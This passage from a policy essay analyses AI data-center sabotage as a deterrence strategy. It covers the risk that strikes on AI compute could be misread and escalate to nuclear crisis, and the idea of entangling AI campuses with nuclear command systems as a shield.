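Supporters of mutual sabotage know that a victim could mistake an act of sabotage for something else. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues want each country's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. In the Bayesian example, that would lower the likelihood ratio from 20 toward 2.

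Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments share any such understanding. They compare AI with nuclear deterrence, where an attack crosses an obvious line, can be seen coming and comes from a known attacker. AI improves gradually, so a country could pass the point its rival considers intolerable without noticing. If American leaders didn't know they had crossed a Chinese red line, they would be slow to suspect that AI was the reason for an attack.

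Hendrycks and Khoja proposed a clearer line, the point at which AI systems take over AI research from people. But that is a change in how a company uses its computers, and it may not be visible from outside. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and the two governments could sincerely disagree about whether it had taken over.

The risk of misreading a strike is greater when its source is unknown. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that AI could produce disinformation to hide who carried out an attack. Officials are less likely to raise nuclear alert levels over an unexplained cooling failure than over a missile, but they might if warning systems developed faults on the same night.

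Better security could also remove options that are safer than missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Delaney describes the opposite policy for those who favor mutual sabotage, which is to keep data centers below the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see inside and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This would carry serious risks, because weak security would also help thieves steal models and let saboteurs tamper with software that armed forces use.

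Wildeford and Delaney also outline an alternative, which they admit is risky, in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes them hard for enemies to understand. Concealment would increase the chance of the mistake that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, in which an attacker hits the wrong data center, perhaps one that its owner's strategic forces rely on.

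*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends threatening rivals' AI projects with sabotage, but it also calls the careful integration of AI into command and control increasingly essential for military strength. A country can safely follow both recommendations only if its command systems don't depend on the sites it expects its rivals to sabotage.

At their May 2026 meeting, Presidents Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a US-China channel on AI, according to CNAS. Officials could use it to explain, long before any strike, which AI projects would alarm them.

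### Isolated command systems and the record so far

One objection is that nuclear powers can protect their command systems whatever happens to AI compute. IAPS notes that they can disconnect these systems from outside networks entirely. Backups also help, because if one system is lost and another takes over, the commander has time to investigate. Together, these points are a strong argument against functional dependence and the main reason the training campus scores so low.

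Isolation and backups offer weaker protection against mistaken beliefs about which systems are working. Leaders have to know that the backup has taken over, and the person who can tell them may be hard to reach during an attack. A system with no network connection may still share a power line or access road with a data center. Isolation also does not remove the danger posed by a missile in flight, since warning crews would react to it before anyone checked which systems were working.

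Another objection is that attacks on data centers in 2026 caused no nuclear crisis. This shows that such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear threats, but there were too few of them to rule out even an alarmingly high risk per strike. If each of Ukraine's five strikes on Russian data centers in October had carried an independent 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear alert, the chance of no alert would still have been 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

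The strikes were also far from independent of one another, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. The case that matters most is one nuclear power destroying AI compute on another nuclear power's territory, and there are no publicly known instances of that.

### Entanglement as a deliberate shield

If rivals hesitate to attack anything connected to nuclear forces, as Kroenig and Massa suggest, a government might deliberately connect its AI campuses to those forces. It could put a campus beside a warning radar, or run a minor nuclear command task on the campus's chips, and then announce that any attack on the site would be an attack on its deterrent. The first Trump administration's 2018 threat to consider nuclear retaliation for attacks on command systems would have covered such a site without any new policy.

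Entanglement deters an attack only if the attacker knows about it and believes it. If it is kept secret, it creates the same risk of inadvertent escalation without deterring anyone. A public announcement might not convince a rival either, because the rival could see that the nuclear task was trivial and had been added for show. Acton worried that the 2018 threat might not be believed, even though it concerned real command systems.

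A shield that makes attacks less likely could still increase the danger of nuclear war. Suppose that, without a shield, a campus has a 10 percent chance of being attacked over some period, and an attack has a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear crisis. The overall risk of a crisis is 0.5 percent. Now suppose that the shield reduces the chance of an attack to 4 percent but raises the chance that an attack causes a crisis to 25 percent. The overall risk doubles to 1 percent. The shield would have to cut the chance of an attack below 2 percent to reduce the overall risk.

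The owner of an AI campus might still want to protect it by entangling it with nuclear command systems. A government that cares most about finishing its model would face far fewer attacks, while other countries would share the added nuclear risk. In a war, the entanglement would also give the enemy a military reason to strike the campus and make the strike easier to defend as lawful.

The American plans to put AI campuses on military bases and nuclear sites could look like such a shield from abroad. Officials have given other reasons, mainly land, electricity and speed, which are enough to explain the plans. But the plans conflict with some of the advice about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers far from cities, which is possible on an isolated base. Delaney advises those who favor mutual sabotage to keep the data centers away from critical military infrastructure too,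 which rules out military bases altogether.

Domestic politics can make the confusion worse. In May 2026, as Americans increasingly opposed new data centers near their homes, the retired Air Force general David Deptula tried to persuade them to accept the buildings. He argued that data infrastructure would be vital for connecting weapons, space systems and missile defenses, and called data "a strategic asset", according to Fortune (2026). A Chinese or Russian planner reading this argument could conclude that an ordinary data center was part of the American missile shield.

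A government could deter attacks on its AI campuses by threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own data centers with conventional weapons or cyberattacks. This would be less dangerous than moving its chips closer to warning radars, and the threat would be more believable than a nuclear one.
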